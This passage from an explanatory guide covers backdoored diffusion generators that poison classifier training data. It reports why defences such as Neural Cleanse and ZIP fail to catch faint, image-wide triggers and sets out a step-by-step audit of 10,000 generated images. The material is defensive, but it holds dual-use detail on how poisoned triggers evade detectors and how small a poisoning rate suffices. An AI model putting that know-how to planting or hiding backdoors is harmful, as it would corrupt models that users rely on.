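Lu and colleagues applied two well-known defences to classifiers trained on their generated images. One of them, Fine-Pruning, removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. As the researchers removed more neurons, they never found a point where the attack success rate was low and ordinary accuracy was still high.

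The other defence, Neural Cleanse, searches for a pattern for each class that moves images from all other classes into it. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it probably has a backdoor. The method measures this difference with an anomaly index and flags values above 2. The backdoored classifiers of Lu and colleagues stayed below that limit, as did those of Xiang and colleagues on all three datasets they tested. A trigger that spreads faintly across the whole image may need a fairly large pattern to reproduce, which would explain why the method fails to detect it.

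*Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* tests a defence called ZIP on a classifier infected by Eidolon. ZIP leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a diffusion model to redraw every image before the classifier receives it. The attack success rate fell from 99.80% to 18.68%, but accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell, from 85.56% to 52.62%.

Some of the remaining 18.68% may be ordinary classification errors, which would account for about 5 percentage points if they were spread evenly over the other classes. The user would still be better off without the generated images, because the same type of classifier reached 82.87% accuracy when trained only on the small set of real photographs, with no backdoor and nothing to redraw.

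The researchers used ZIP's default settings, and redrawing may damage CIFAR-10's tiny pictures more than larger ones. They also suspect classifiers trained on few real images are especially sensitive to the distortions. Better settings might reduce the damage, but the user would still have to run a diffusion model for every picture the classifier receives.

### An audit of 10,000 generated images

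Suppose a user has generated 1,000 images for each of ten classes. The audit should begin by checking where the generator came from. An original release from its publisher is safer than a fine-tuned copy from an unknown account. If the user needs the copy, they can also generate a few hundred images per class with an unrelated generator to compare against later. They should keep the prompt for every image so they can trace a suspicious group of images back to the words that produced it. A prompt scan is worthwhile if the prompts are varied and the generator's weights are available.

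The label check comes next, and its model should not share an encoder with the generator. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, that rules out OpenAI's ViT-L/14. A SigLIP model or a classifier trained on trusted photographs would be better. The user should first measure the model's accuracy on trusted images from the same ten classes, because accuracy near 10%, as on SVHN, would make the check useless. After running the check, they should compare pass rates across classes and look at some of the rejected images in each.

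A person then inspects a random sample of the accepted images. If a fraction p of them is faulty, the probability that a sample of n contains no fault is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest fault rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, with 95% confidence. For 300 images,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

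| Images inspected, none faulty | Highest plausible fault rate | Faulty images among 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 850 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 265 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 90 |
| 600 | 0.5% | about 45 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 25 |

Finding one fault among the 300 images would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes the inspector recognises every fault. Guo's annotator missed 4 of 14 known errors, and at that miss rate the limit for 300 images with no faults found would be about 1.4%.

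A limit of 1% is good enough for ordinary labelling errors but not for poisoning. In the Eidolon experiments, a trigger in 1% of the generated images gave an attack success rate of about 84%. The limit is also looser for single classes. If the 300 images include 30 from each class, up to about 9% of any one class could still be faulty. Inspecting 300 accepted images from every class reduces this to about 1%, but checking those 3,000 images takes two and a half hours at three seconds each. That is reasonable for a dataset that will train an important classifier.

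The limit applies only to faults that a person can see, so it does not cover invisible triggers like InvLBA's, which people could not find even when they knew what to look for.

Finding such triggers requires searching for something that many images of a class share. One way is to train a classifier for a few passes and list the 10% of images with the lowest scores, as CGD does. With ten equal classes, a list of 900 images should include roughly 90 from each. If 500 come from one class, that class is worth a closer look, though its images may just be very similar to each other.

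Averaging the images of a class can reveal a faint pattern that stays in the same place. If a pixel's value typically varies by 60 steps out of 255 between pictures, the random variation in an average of 900 pictures is 60 divided by the square root of 900, or 2 steps. A pattern that shifts the pixel by 8 steps would be hard to see in a single picture but would stand out in the average. Real regularities, such as a bright sky, will also appear, so the user should compare this average with one made from the unrelated generator's pictures of the same class. Differences in style between the two generators should affect most classes, so a difference confined to one class is more suspicious. Averaging will miss a trigger that moves or adapts to the picture.

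The last step is to test the trained classifier with any pattern found. The user adds the pattern to 1,000 trusted photographs from the other nine classes and counts how many the classifier assigns to the suspicious class before and after. If the number rises from 20 to 400, the pattern has a strong effect. Repeating the test on a second classifier, trained on the unrelated generator's pictures, shows whether the effect has an ordinary explanation. For example, both classifiers might associate a collar with dogs, but only the first should respond to a planted trigger. Neural Cleanse can search for patterns that the user has not thought of, but given the results of Lu and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues, finding none is weak evidence that the classifier has no trigger.

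If the test confirms a backdoor, the user should discard everything from that generator and train a new classifier. Deleting only the images where the pattern is visible is not enough, because the remaining triggered images can still create a strong backdoor, as in the Eidolon example.
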